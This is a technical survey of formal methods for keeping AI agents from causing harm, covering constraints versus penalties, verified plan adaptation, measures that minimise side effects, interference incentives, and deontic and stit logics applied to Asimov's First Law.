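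Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that most users had about half of their meetings delayed and that the agents usually made at least half of those delays themselves. The agents also closed five of the seven auctions that assigned research presentations without human intervention. Scerri and colleagues judge that the MDP consistently led the agents to make sensible decisions about when to act alone. It is clear from the counts that people relied on the agents, but not how many of the delays were mistaken.

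### Hard constraints and large penalties

A designer could try to replace constraints with a large penalty for harm. The disk example shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose freeing the disk quickly is worth 10 units to the user, and checking the tape copy before deletion takes enough time to reduce this to 9. The last two columns give the probability of losing paper.tex under two assumptions about the equipment.

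| Option | Reward | Risk if checks never fail | Risk if everything can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, delete | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Copy, check, delete | 9 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose checks never fail. A constraint that forbids losing the document rules out the first option, so the agent checks the copy. If a loss instead carries a penalty of K units, the first option is worth 10 − K/1,000. When K is 500, the value is 9.5, which is more than the 9 units from checking, so the agent skips the check. When K is 2,000, the value is 8, so the agent checks.

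If a better tape drive reduces the first risk to one in a million and K stays at 2,000, skipping the check is worth 9.998, so the agent skips it again. Only a penalty above 1,000,000 would prevent this, while the constraint still forbids the shortcut. In a finite model like this one, some large enough penalty always reproduces the constraint's choice, as long as a riskless option exists. But to set that penalty, the designer must know the smallest risk and the largest gain the agent will ever face.

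Penalties can also have unexpected effects on how often an agent consults people. Scerri and colleagues found in experiments that their agents acted alone more when the penalty for rescheduling was very low or very high, and less when it was in between. A user who wants to be consulted therefore does better to state that directly than to rely on a higher penalty.

However, the constraint is not obviously preferable when the risk is one in a million. If the owner could retype the document in an hour, she would probably accept that risk to save time. The constraint gives her no way to express how much the document matters.

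### When every option carries some risk

In the last column of the table, checks can miss an error and the disk may fail while it holds the only copy. Every option therefore carries some risk of loss, and doing nothing is ten times as risky as copying with a check. No policy satisfies the constraint, and the constraint does not distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000. An infinite penalty does not distinguish the options either, because it gives each an expected value of minus infinity. A finite penalty of 2,000 still separates them, with expected values of 8 for copying without a check, 8.98 for copying with a check and −0.2 for doing nothing.

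One remedy is to limit the probability of harm instead of requiring it to be zero. A limit of 1 in 50,000 would allow only the option with the check. Researchers who study constrained MDPs use similar limits, usually on expected total cost. The limit must cover a stated time span, because an agent that runs an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 on each order has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one loss in 10,000 orders.

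Another remedy is to choose the least risky option and use the reward only to break ties. This always gives an answer, but the agent would abandon a useful task to reduce the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,001.

Both risk columns may also apply to the same machine. A designer who has never seen a check fail might enter zero, and the algorithm would then certify a plan that occasionally destroys documents. Pynadath and Tambe's proof guarantees obedience within the model, so the guarantee holds for a user only where the designer's zeros are correct.

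### Plans that change through learning

In the work described so far, the agent's model and plan stay fixed after the designer checks them. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) addresses agents that keep modifying their plans after deployment. Gordon illustrates the danger of well-meant changes with a 1991 incident in which the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to New York's power grid to relieve a shortage. The local grid overloaded, AT&T lost power, and the failure spread through its network until air travel stopped nationwide. People had made that change by hand, but Gordon expected software to make such changes increasingly often.

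She represents a plan as a finite-state automaton, with a set of states, the actions allowed in each, and rules for which state comes next. Her example has three machines on another planet. A far rover collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander can receive, pause, or transmit data to Earth. The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so the combined plan has 12 joint states. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049 joint states.

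Gordon replaces "do no harm" with specific properties that her agents must satisfy. She writes these properties in temporal logic, using □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually".

- An Invariance property forbids something at every step. The intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting: □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit).
- A Response property requires one action to be followed by another. If the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive: □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive).

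Response properties can express a version of restore for agents that never stop. Weld and Etzioni define restore in terms of a plan's final state, but the plans of these agents have no final state. A response property can instead require that whenever the agent uncompresses a file, it eventually compresses it again, though it sets no deadline for doing so.

Before deployment, a program called a model checker searches all reachable joint states. It either confirms that every sequence of actions allowed by the plan satisfies the property or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that violates it. After each learning step, the agents must check the plan again. If the check fails, they use the counterexample to choose a different modification or a repair, although Gordon does not develop a repair method.

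Gordon shows that deleting an action from a plan never requires re-verification. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete L-transmit without checking its plan again. A plan has a property when every infinite sequence of actions it allows has that property. Deletion removes sequences and adds none, so if all the original sequences had the property, the remaining ones do too. This holds for both Invariance and Response properties.

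Modifications that add sequences have no such guarantee. In the example, the team can reach a joint state where the intermediary must deliver and the lander is ready to receive. If the lander learned that it may also transmit in that state, it could do so while the intermediary delivers, which is the forbidden combination. Gordon proves that several operators that change the automaton's transitions are safe for particular classes of properties, and gives counterexamples for others.

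Deleting an action can preserve a property and still leave the team stuck. If the lander deletes L-receive, no infinite sequence in which the far rover delivers survives, because each one contained a later L-receive. The Response property still holds, but only because the team gets stuck after a delivery, when the lander has no permitted action left. The argument for deletion therefore needs a separate check that the modified plan always leaves each agent something to do.

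For operators without a general guarantee, Gordon devised incremental algorithms that recheck only the parts of the plan that a change can affect. In the best case, one of them ran half a billion times faster than standard verification from scratch, but the work of verifying a joint plan still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Designers could instead block forbidden actions at the moment of execution. Gordon objects that this gives no assurance that the plan is still good without the blocked action. Later researchers nevertheless pursued the idea with "shields", components that stop a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) describes one established method, which compiles temporal-logic properties like Gordon's into a shield in advance. This method requires a model of the environment's behavior, and the computation grows exponentially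 with the number of state and action dimensions.

Gordon's automata cover every choice the agents might make, but they leave out the uncertainty that the MDP was built to handle, because every chosen action is modeled as carried out. If the intermediary's arm jams during a delivery, a verified plan may still record the delivery as completed.

### Orders from people who may be wrong

Friday's MDP assumed that any reply from a user was correct. Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006) could not assume this in *Asimovian Multiagents*, which applies Asimov's first two laws to mixed teams of humans and agents. Unexpected failures in such teams had prompted the work. They identify three obstacles: Asimov wrote the laws for one robot and one human, each application needs a concrete definition of "harm", and neither the humans nor the agents have perfect information.

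Their research group's disaster simulator, DEFACTO, is a training tool for incident commanders (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005, *The DEFACTO System*). It simulates the coordination of large numbers of fire engines, police cars and other responders, and a human commander can advise the agents. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, report that following human advice sometimes made the team perform worse in the simulations. They conclude that agents can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input.

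Asimov's ranking allows an agent to disobey an order that would bring humans to harm, but the agent must first recognize such an order. Schurr and colleagues point out that the commander may see the disaster as a whole but lack timely, accurate information about each agent's surroundings. An order that looks wrong to a single fire engine may therefore be either mistaken or sound. The commander might send the engine down a road without knowing that it is blocked, or move it from a large fire to a small one because the small one is next to a fuel depot.

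"Refuse orders that would probably do harm" is a poor rule because it can reject orders that reduce harm on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that following an order will lose three extra buildings, and a 40 per cent chance that the commander knows something that will save six. The order will probably do harm, but on average it saves 0.6 of a building (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3). A constraint that demands zero probability of harm would also reject it.

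*Asimovian Multiagents* instead requires agents to detect such uncertainty and overcome it while following the laws. The agent in the example could ask the commander the reason for the order. If the answer settled the question and one building were lost during the delay, asking would save 1.4 buildings on average (0.4 × 6 − 1). If two were lost, asking would save only 0.4, and the agent would do better to obey at once.

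## Side effects that no constraint mentions

A constraint protects only what someone has listed. The backup rule keeps paper.tex safe, but no rule mentions links. If a web page links to the document, the agent may copy it to tape and delete it from the disk, which breaks the link. The broken link is a side effect, a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. Some planning researchers have made listed conditions easier to enforce. Other researchers have tried to do without the list, either by having the agent change as little as possible or by having it preserve what others can do afterwards.

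### Conditions that someone has listed

The simplest listed condition is one that must never be true. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) calls this an avoid condition. Let φ be a statement about a single state, such as "paper.tex is neither on disk nor on tape". A plan complies if φ is false in the initial state and after every action. Unlike dont-disturb, this rule makes no allowance for violations that exist at the start, so if φ is already true, not even the empty plan complies.

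A modeller can make a planner avoid φ by adding "φ is false" to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. Steinmetz and colleagues found this often ineffective because of the overhead, and looked for ways to recognize early that φ has become unavoidable. Suppose the disk agent permanently ejects its only tape. φ is still false, because the document is on disk, but the agent can now reach its goal only by deleting the sole copy. A planner that only tests φ in each state would keep exploring every sequence of actions from this point.

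One of their methods learns sets of such states, called traps, during the search. No path leads from a trap to the goal without making φ true, so the planner can discard any state that falls into one. Another method groups similar states into blocks and checks whether every path from a block to the goal passes through a block where φ holds in every state. In tests that included road maps with forbidden combinations of road segments, these methods often did better than the simpler ones, particularly at proving that no compliant plan exists. Such a proof allows a planner to refuse an order instead of continuing to search.

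Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, edit the actions instead of filtering the plans. They give a planner the unwanted outcome as its goal. If it finds a plan, their algorithms look for the smallest set of action edits that makes the outcome unreachable. In their example, an office must never both approve an application and escalate it for review. The planner finds a plan in which staff submit an application, escalate it because of concerns about the client, and then approve it directly. Requiring a "safe client" before direct approval would block this plan.

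The algorithms use three kinds of edit. They can add a precondition, stop an action from making a fact true, or have an action make a fact false. None of these edits can create a new way to reach the same outcome. The fastest algorithm succeeded on all 90 test tasks. It picks one part of the outcome and removes it from the effects of every action that produces it. On the synthetic tasks, it made 47.8 per cent more edits than necessary. A breadth-first search, which guarantees the fewest edits, solved 42 of the 90 tasks within the limit of 30 minutes per task.

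Counting edits is a crude way to choose a repair, because the count ignores what the system can still do. Striking "approved" from the effects of direct approval is also a single edit, but the office could then no longer approve anyone directly. Pozanco and colleagues noticed some odd repairs. One allowed an action only if a block was on top of itself, and another let a satellite calibrate an instrument only if the instrument was already calibrated.

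The designer must also be able to carry out the edit. A designer who controls the office's procedures can add a precondition to them. But suppose a model of the disk lists the loss of a document as an effect of "delete". Removing that effect makes the loss unreachable in the model, while the real command still destroys the document.

### Counting changed facts

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define side effects without a list of constraints. A plan has a fluent side effect if it leaves a fluent true that was neither true at the start nor part of the goal, or if it leaves a fluent false that was true at the start. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the goal has fewer such effects. They argue that an agent without better information should leave the world as close as possible to how it found it, though they do not claim that every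 change is bad.

The disk example shows what can go wrong when the goal is "disk use is below 90 per cent" and only the other two fluents count.

| Plan | Changed fluents | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | paper.tex is no longer on disk | 1 |
| Copy, delete | paper.tex is no longer on disk; paper.tex is on tape | 2 |

The fluent-preserving plan destroys the document. Making a backup counts as a change, just as losing the original does, so counting changes penalizes plans that include a backup.

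To find fluent-preserving plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve it. They add an action called "end", which is possible only once the goal holds and which rules out all ordinary actions afterwards. They then add two bookkeeping actions for each fluent outside the goal. One has cost 0 and is possible only if the fluent has its initial value. The other has cost 1 and is possible only if the value has changed. The new goal requires one of the two for each of these fluents. In the disk example, the lowest-cost plan is to delete, end, record the missing disk copy at cost 1 and record the unchanged tape at cost 0. Ordinary actions have cost 0, so the planner prefers a fifty-step plan to a two-step plan if the longer one changes even one fewer fluent.

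Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, bring the cost of actions back in. They define the disruption of a plan π as

D(π) = |I △ Γ(I, π)|,

where I is the set of fluents true at the start, Γ(I, π) is the set true after the plan, and △ collects the fluents that belong to one set but not the other. Disruption includes the changes that the goal itself requires. Every successful plan makes those, so D ranks plans in the same order as the number of fluent side effects does, and it also prefers the plan that destroys paper.tex. What is new is that the planner minimizes the plan's cost plus ω times its disruption, where the user chooses the weight ω.

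In their logistics example, a truck and a green package are at C and a blue package is at B. The green package must go to A and the blue one to C. The truck can fetch the blue package first and finish at A, or deliver the green one first and finish back at C. Both plans take the same number of actions, but the first has a disruption of 6 and the second has a disruption of 4. Each object that ends up in a new place adds 2, because one statement of location becomes false and another becomes true. The second plan leaves the truck where it started, which is useful if C is its depot.

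They offer two ways to compute such plans. The "lazy" compilation checks every fluent after the goal has been reached, much as Klassen and colleagues do. The "eager" compilation only adds penalties to the original actions. Each action is penalized by ω for every fluent it sets to the opposite of its value at the start of the plan. This is simpler, but it also penalizes changes that the plan later undoes. If an agent uncompresses a report to print it, compressing the report again doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

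The exact measure required a lot of computation. Within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, a standard planner solved 948 of 1,847 benchmark tasks when minimizing only action costs. With ω set to 1, it solved 893 under the eager compilation and 123 under the lazy one. Two of the 66 domains accounted for 65 of those 123. The lazy version took between ten and a hundred thousand times as long on many tasks.

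In most cases, the lowest-cost plan was already no more disruptive than the one the compilation found. The lazy compilation found a less disruptive plan in 10 per cent of the tasks it solved at the lowest weight and in 37 per cent at the highest. In one satellite task, it reduced disruption from 8 to 3 but raised the plan's cost from 9 to 12. These benchmarks are a weak test, however, because they were designed to challenge planners and mostly model only the facts that the goals require.

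### Preserving what other agents can do

Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a side effect is good or bad often depends on whom it affects. A robot that keeps a screwdriver is better equipped, but others who need one are worse off. They therefore measure how a plan affects what other agents can do next. In their setting, the acting agent first completes its plan, and then some agent, possibly the same one, pursues a goal of its own. They compare this to roommates who cook separately in a shared kitchen.

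A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could reach a goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. Let H be a list of pairs (Ĝ, i), where agent i can reach goal Ĝ at the start, and let each pair have a weight w(Ĝ, i). A plan's score is the sum of the weights of the pairs whose agent can no longer reach its goal. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that this agent will pursue this goal next, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to make the next agent's goal unreachable.

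In their Canadian wildlife example, a robot truck must cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If every weight is 1 and the truck drives straight to the factory, its plan scores 3, because the oil cuts off all three goals. But the truck can clean as many as three cells on its way. If it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon the fountain, so only the wood is cut off and the score falls to 1.

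The raccoon then has to take a different route from the one it had planned, and replanning takes effort. Klassen and colleagues therefore also define a policy side effect. A plan has one if an agent following a fixed policy would have reached its goal before the plan was carried out but not afterwards. The cleaning plan has two, because the beaver's route to the wood and the raccoon's original route to the fountain no longer work. Any plan that makes a goal unreachable also makes every policy for reaching it fail, but a plan can make a policy fail while the goal stays reachable.

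In the disk example, a goal-preserving agent would choose "copy, delete" over plain deletion if H contained the goal that the owner can read paper.tex, and if she could restore files from tape in the model. Plain deletion makes this goal unreachable, while "copy, delete" does not. A policy-preserving agent might still treat the two plans as equally harmful, because a policy of opening the file from the disk fails after either one.

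Both measures also reduce to cost-minimizing planning. For policies, the method works backwards through each listed plan of another agent to find the condition under which its last action, its last two actions and so on would still reach the goal. If one of these conditions holds at the end, the planner can check off the plan at zero cost. Otherwise, the weight is added to the total cost. In the raccoon example, the conditions specify the raccoon's position and which of the remaining cells on its route are free of oil.

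Goals take more work, because the planner has to find out whether the beaver could reach the tree by any route. Once the truck has reached the factory, a special action copies the value of every fluent. The planner then searches for a route to the tree using the beaver's actions, records the result, resets the world to the copy and moves to the next goal. Each goal that it records as a failure adds its weight to the total that the planner minimizes. Klassen and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the optimal plans for the rewritten problems correspond exactly to the plans that preserve fluents, policies or goals.

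They ran all three versions on the wildlife example and on problems about aircraft carrying passengers, hoists storing crates, and robots painting floor tiles that no robot can stand on afterwards. The table shows total results for the ten distinct problems. A dash marks a figure they do not report.

| Kind of plan | Fluent side effects | Policies defeated, of 52 | Goals put out of reach, of 27 |
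|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | – | 11 | – |
| Goal-preserving | – | – | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to protect the other agents' goals. In the wildlife example, the fluent-preserving truck caused 13 side effects instead of 17 but still blocked all three goals, because each oily cell counts as one side effect whether or not an animal needs that cell. In one floor-painting problem, the fluent-preserving plan had 2 side effects instead of 6 but blocked a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan.

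The policy-preserving plans made a clear difference. The evidence for goal preservation is weaker, because ordinary plans made goals unreachable in only three of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues chose domains in which agents could interfere with one another, so we can't infer from the totals how often such interference happens elsewhere.

Ordinary planning took at most half a second per problem, while goal-preserving planning took between 14 and 97 seconds. Irrelevant objects also slowed planning. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one storage problem without changing the task, the time to compile the problem and find a fluent-preserving plan rose from about 8 seconds to more than three and a half minutes. This is a serious limitation because the method can protect things that no constraint mentions only if its model includes them.

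The list H also brings back the original problem. If the list is short, the agent may obstruct any goal not on it, and Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals could make matters worse for the others. If H contains every possible goal, harmless changes count again, because somebody could want any fact restored. Weights help only if someone can estimate what people are likely to want. The score also counts each goal separately, so a plan that leaves enough flour for either of two roommates to bake, but not both, counts as harmless even if both want to.

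### Stopping changes that others want

In classical planning only the agent acts, so none of these planning measures gives it a reason to stop other people from acting. When other people can act, counting changed facts becomes dangerous. If a user writes a new document while the agent is working, the final state differs from the initial state by one more fact, and the agent could improve its score by deleting the document. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which earlier AI safety work had pointed out.

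In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) address the problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. They give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the environment, and all states are equally likely to be the target. A task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1, and an impossible task is worth nothing. An agent that breaks a vase therefore loses the value of every task that requires the vase to be intact.

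This reward by itself encourages interference. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Once she has eaten it, no task that involves the dish is possible, so the agent gains by taking it off the belt. The researchers say that an agent has an interference incentive if some course of action earns more than the default one (such as doing nothing) when the reward for the current task is removed.

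Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary twin that has followed the default from the start. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the twin needs n′, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. The twin lets the person eat the dish, so future tasks that involve it are worth nothing whether or not the agent interferes. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has a predictable result.

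In small grid worlds, agents that computed the extra reward exactly avoided the side effects and left the sushi alone. In the largest world, only a neural-network approximation was feasible, and an agent using it still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, against 3 for an agent with no extra reward. In the sushi world, the approximate agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 with it.

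The result depends on what "by default" means, and Krakovna and colleagues leave that choice to the designer. For a robot driving on a motorway, doing nothing could mean switching off the motor or holding its present speed. The result also depends on when the inaction is assumed to begin. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the agent compares its actions with doing nothing from now on, it has no reason to shut the door, because the door is already open and the vase will break by default. It does have a reason if it compares them with having done nothing since the start.

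The penalty also applies to harmless changes. If the fluents are independent and each is either true or false, permanently fixing any one of them makes half of all target states unreachable. Snapping a dry twig therefore incurs about the same penalty as smashing the vase.

### Which facts the model contains

A count of changed facts depends on how the modeller chose to describe the world. Suppose she adds two fluents to the model of the disk, both of which follow from the others: "at least one copy exists" and "the owner can recover the text". The numbers of fluent side effects become:

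| Fluents that count | Delete | Copy, delete |
|---|---|---|
| On disk; on tape | 1 | 2 |
| The same, and "at least one copy exists" | 2 | 2 |
| The same, and "the owner can recover the text" | 3 | 2 |

Each plan does the same things to the disk in every row, yet the preferred plan changes from the one that loses the document to the one that saves it. A modeller could instead give important fluents a larger weight, as Klassen and colleagues suggest for the vase, but she would then have to list what matters again. Measures based on goals are more robust because a fluent that merely restates others does not affect which agents can reach which goals.

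No measure can reflect a fact that the model leaves out. If the model has no fluent for oil, the truck's direct route changes only the truck's position and blocks no animal in the model, so it gets a perfect score on goals and policies even though it strands the real animals. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that this dependence on what the model includes will matter more as programs learn planning models from data. People who write a model by hand usually choose its fluents and goals together. Someone who uses a learned model may not know which fluents it has, or how small an object must be for the fluent "small" to apply, and may also expect the planner to fill in common-sense limits by itself.

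They see an advantage in learned models too, since a large vocabulary may include vases and oil even if the user never mentions them. This requires the learning algorithm to record more effects of an action than those that serve a particular goal. They also call for planning benchmarks that test safety, because the standard ones assume that the goal includes everything people want.

Facts about what people know are especially easy to leave out of constraints. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) defines epistemic side effects as unintended changes to agents' knowledge or beliefs. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may damage nothing and still leave a person unable to find the plates. If it knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, the next person to walk in may not know the floor is wet.

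*Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), by the same researchers, reports an extension of an existing reinforcement-learning method that avoids some of these effects in certain cases. The general problem remains open, partly because it is unclear which beliefs an agent should protect. Minimizing all changes in belief would stop the robot from telling anyone anything new. Minimizing false beliefs would have it tell children the truth about the tooth fairy. Even a true belief can mislead someone. For example, a robot that leaves a cupboard open may show a person that there is food inside, but not that the food has expired.

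## Obligation as an operator: what ought to be and what an agent ought to do

A count of side effects shows which of an agent's plans is better, but not that the agent ought to follow that plan or violates a duty by following another. Deontic logicians express this with an operator that turns a sentence into a statement of obligation. The choice of operator matters for harm-avoidance rules because "it ought to be that Ann is unhurt" and "the robot ought to see to it that Ann is unhurt" are different claims.

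### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) has one operator, O, and O*p* reads "it ought to be that *p*". Bringsjord and colleagues present the system as three kinds of axiom and two rules of inference:

- Every tautology, such as "*p* or not *p*", is an axiom.
- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be.
- D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If *p* ought to be, its opposite is not also something that ought to be.
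- Modus ponens: from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, infer O*p*.

Necessitation applies only to what the logic can prove without further assumptions, so the fact that paper.tex is missing does not imply that it ought to be missing. D is the assumption that obligations never conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* lists it as the "No Conflicts" axiom.

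The usual interpretation relies on possible worlds, as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) explain in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. A model assigns each world a set of ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. O*p* is true at a world if *p* is true in all of its ideal alternatives. D holds because each world must have at least one ideal alternative, and *p* and ¬*p* cannot both be true in it. The actual world need not be ideal, so "paper.tex ought to have a backup" can be true when no backup exists.

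SDL also derives obligations that sound wrong. Let *t* be "paper.tex is on tape" and *d* be "paper.tex is deleted". The formula *t* → (*t* ∨ *d*) is a tautology, so necessitation gives O(*t* → (*t* ∨ *d*)), and K then gives O*t* → O(*t* ∨ *d*). If the document ought to be on tape, it ought to be on tape or deleted. In Ross's original version, if one ought to mail a letter, one ought to mail it or burn it. The derived obligation causes no problem for a program that keeps the original on record, since deleting the document does not satisfy O*t*. But a program that passed on only the derived obligation would mislead the recipient.

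### What is missing without an agent

Suppose a warehouse robot may not injure a worker named Ann. One could write this rule as O¬*a*, where *a* is "Ann has an injury". If a loose shelf injures her, the world is not as it ought to be, but the formula does not identify anyone who failed in a duty. One could instead write O¬*r*, where *r* is "the robot injures Ann". The English sentence names the robot, but SDL treats *r* as a single letter with no internal structure, so the same formula could express a duty of the robot or of the technician who should have switched it off. The formula also does not connect *r* to the robot's options, so a program cannot work out from the formula which movements the rule excludes.

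Von Wright's first system applied its operators to acts. Logicians later applied them to propositions instead, partly under the influence of modal logic in the 1960s. In *How deontic logic ought to be*, Goranko (2020) uses von Wright's terms to describe this as a shift from ought-to-do to ought-to-be.

For simple cases the loss may not matter. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rewrote the example of the two hospital robots in plain SDL, using sentence letters such as act(ag1, term) for "robot 1 ends life support". Their theorem prover confirmed which ethical code guarantees the best outcome. But each robot has only one named act, which it either performs or does not. The example therefore doesn't require working out what a robot can guarantee whatever the others do, which often determines whether a robot can avoid an injury.

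### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic adds an operator for agency, [x]*p*, which reads "agent x sees to it that *p*". Belnap, Perloff and Xu developed it using a model of time as a branching tree. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course of events. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. The agent's choice rules out every history outside one group but does not determine which history within that group occurs.

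The definitions follow from this picture. At a given moment and history:

- [x]*p* is true if *p* is true on every history in the choice that x is making.
- □*p*, "it is settled that *p*", is true if *p* is true on every history through the moment.
- ◇*p*, "*p* is possible", is true if *p* is true on at least one of them.

Stit logicians also assume that agents are independent, meaning that no agent can keep another from making an available choice at the same moment (Lyon and van Berkel 2024, *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*). Every combination of one choice per agent must therefore leave at least one history open.

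In stit logic, to see to something is to guarantee it. Suppose the warehouse robot can drive down an aisle or wait, while Ann can step into the aisle or stay out. The robot hits her only if it drives and she steps in. By waiting, the robot sees to it that it does not hit her, because it doesn't hit her on either remaining history, whether she steps in or stays out. If it drives and she steps in, it hits her but does not *see to it* that it hits her, because she could have stayed out.

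### The gambling example

One can try to define an agent's duty by combining this operator with the older O. "Agent x ought to see to it that *p*" would then be written O[x]*p*, which reads "it ought to be that x sees to it that *p*". To apply O to a branching tree, one can assign each history a value and count O*p* as true if *p* is true on all the best histories.

This reduction separates some meanings that SDL conflates. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes, gives the example "Albert ought to win the medal", which may mean that he deserves it or that he had better train hard. If Albert wins in the best history but cannot guarantee a win, then "it ought to be that Albert wins" is true, but "it ought to be that Albert sees to it that he wins" is false.

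But Horty (2001) showed in *Agency and deontic logic* that the reduction fails. In his best-known counterexample, an agent with five dollars can gamble or refrain. Pigozzi and van der Torre give the values as follows.

| Choice | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 or 0 |
| Refrain | 5 |

The best history is the one in which the agent wins. On that history she sees to it that she gambles, because she gambles on every history in the choice she makes. So it ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles. But the odds are unspecified, and an agent who might lose everything has no evident duty to gamble.

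Horty's remedy is to rank choices instead of histories, using the idea of dominance from decision theory. The Bochum notes define it in four steps:

1. A choice K *weakly dominates* a choice K′ if, for every combination of choices by the other agents, each history that K leaves open is at least as good as each history that K′ leaves open.
2. K *strongly dominates* K′ if K weakly dominates K′ and K′ does not weakly dominate K.
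3. A choice is *optimal* if no other choice strongly dominates it.
4. Agent x ought to see to it that *p*, written ⊙ₓ*p*, if every optimal choice of x guarantees *p*.

The gambling example involves no other agents. Neither choice dominates the other, because gambling can yield 0 or 10 and refraining yields 5. Both choices are therefore optimal, so the agent has no obligation to gamble or to refrain.

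Changing one number shows that the two kinds of ought can differ in either direction. If refraining is worth 10, the same as winning, the best histories include one in which the agent gambles and wins, so it is not the case that it ought to be that she refrains. But refraining strongly dominates gambling, since it is never worse and may be better, so she ought to refrain.

### Dominance and dangerous choices

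Horty's numbers can also be applied to the warehouse. Suppose driving is worth 10 if Ann stays out and 0 if the robot hits her, while waiting is worth 5 either way. On the old analysis it ought to be that the robot drives, because the best history is a fast delivery down an empty aisle, but on Horty's analysis the robot has no duty to drive.

But the robot does not acquire a duty to wait, because driving is still better if Ann stays out, so waiting does not dominate it. Lowering the value of hitting her from 0 to minus one million does not change this. The robot would have a duty to wait only if waiting were at least as good as driving even when the aisle stays empty, which would require giving a fast delivery no value. A Markov decision process with a finite penalty would account for the size and probability of the injury, but dominance does not. The Bochum notes mention a later version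 of stit logic, published by Broersen in 2013, that adds probabilities.

Comparing choices case by case is also sound only if the agent's choice doesn't influence which case arises. The notes give the example of a student who decides to slack because slacking has a higher value than studying whether she passes (6 against 4) or fails (2 against 0). If studying raises her chance of passing from 10 to 80 per cent, studying has the higher expected value, 3.2 against 2.4. The same reasoning could lead a robot not to brake, because braking wastes time whether or not a collision occurs. Horty's definition excludes this argument because its cases are only the simultaneous choices of other agents, which stit logic assumes are independent of the agent's own choice.

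### What Murakami's axioms added

Horty defined obligation in terms of models, and a program cannot check infinitely many models to find out what follows from a rule. In 2004, Murakami supplied axioms and rules of inference and proved that they yield exactly the valid formulas, meaning those true in all of Horty's models. A program can therefore reason about these obligations by manipulating formulas. Murakami also showed that the logic is decidable. Every formula that is not valid fails in some finite model, so an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid.

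Taken by itself, ⊙ₓ behaves much like the O of SDL. *Agency and obligation*, an early paper on the dominance account, reported that the account yields a normal operator, one that obeys K and necessitation. This may explain the claim, repeated by Furbach and colleagues, that Murakami's logic is not essentially different from SDL. The difference lies in the formulas that connect obligation with choice, such as ⊙ₓ*p* → ◇[x]*p*. This formula cannot be stated in SDL, and it causes trouble for the First Law.

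The logic is decidable, but deciding it can be slow. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that stit logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide it. In 2024 they published the first procedure that decides Horty's logic by searching for proofs, and it returns either a proof or a countermodel. For a rule about robots, a countermodel would be a concrete situation in which the rule fails to forbid the action in question.

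### The First Law as a formula

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello placed their version of the First Law in a footnote. In the notation used here, it is

∀x ∀y ∀*p* ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(*p*, y) → ⊙ₓ¬*p*)).

Here ∀ means "for every", and *p* stands for any state of affairs. Bringsjord and colleagues note that the formula requires a more expressive logic than the one they use for their hospital robots. Murakami's logic has no quantifiers such as "for every robot", so her decidability result does not cover the formula. With a fixed list of robots, humans and injuries, one could write out each instance separately in her logic.

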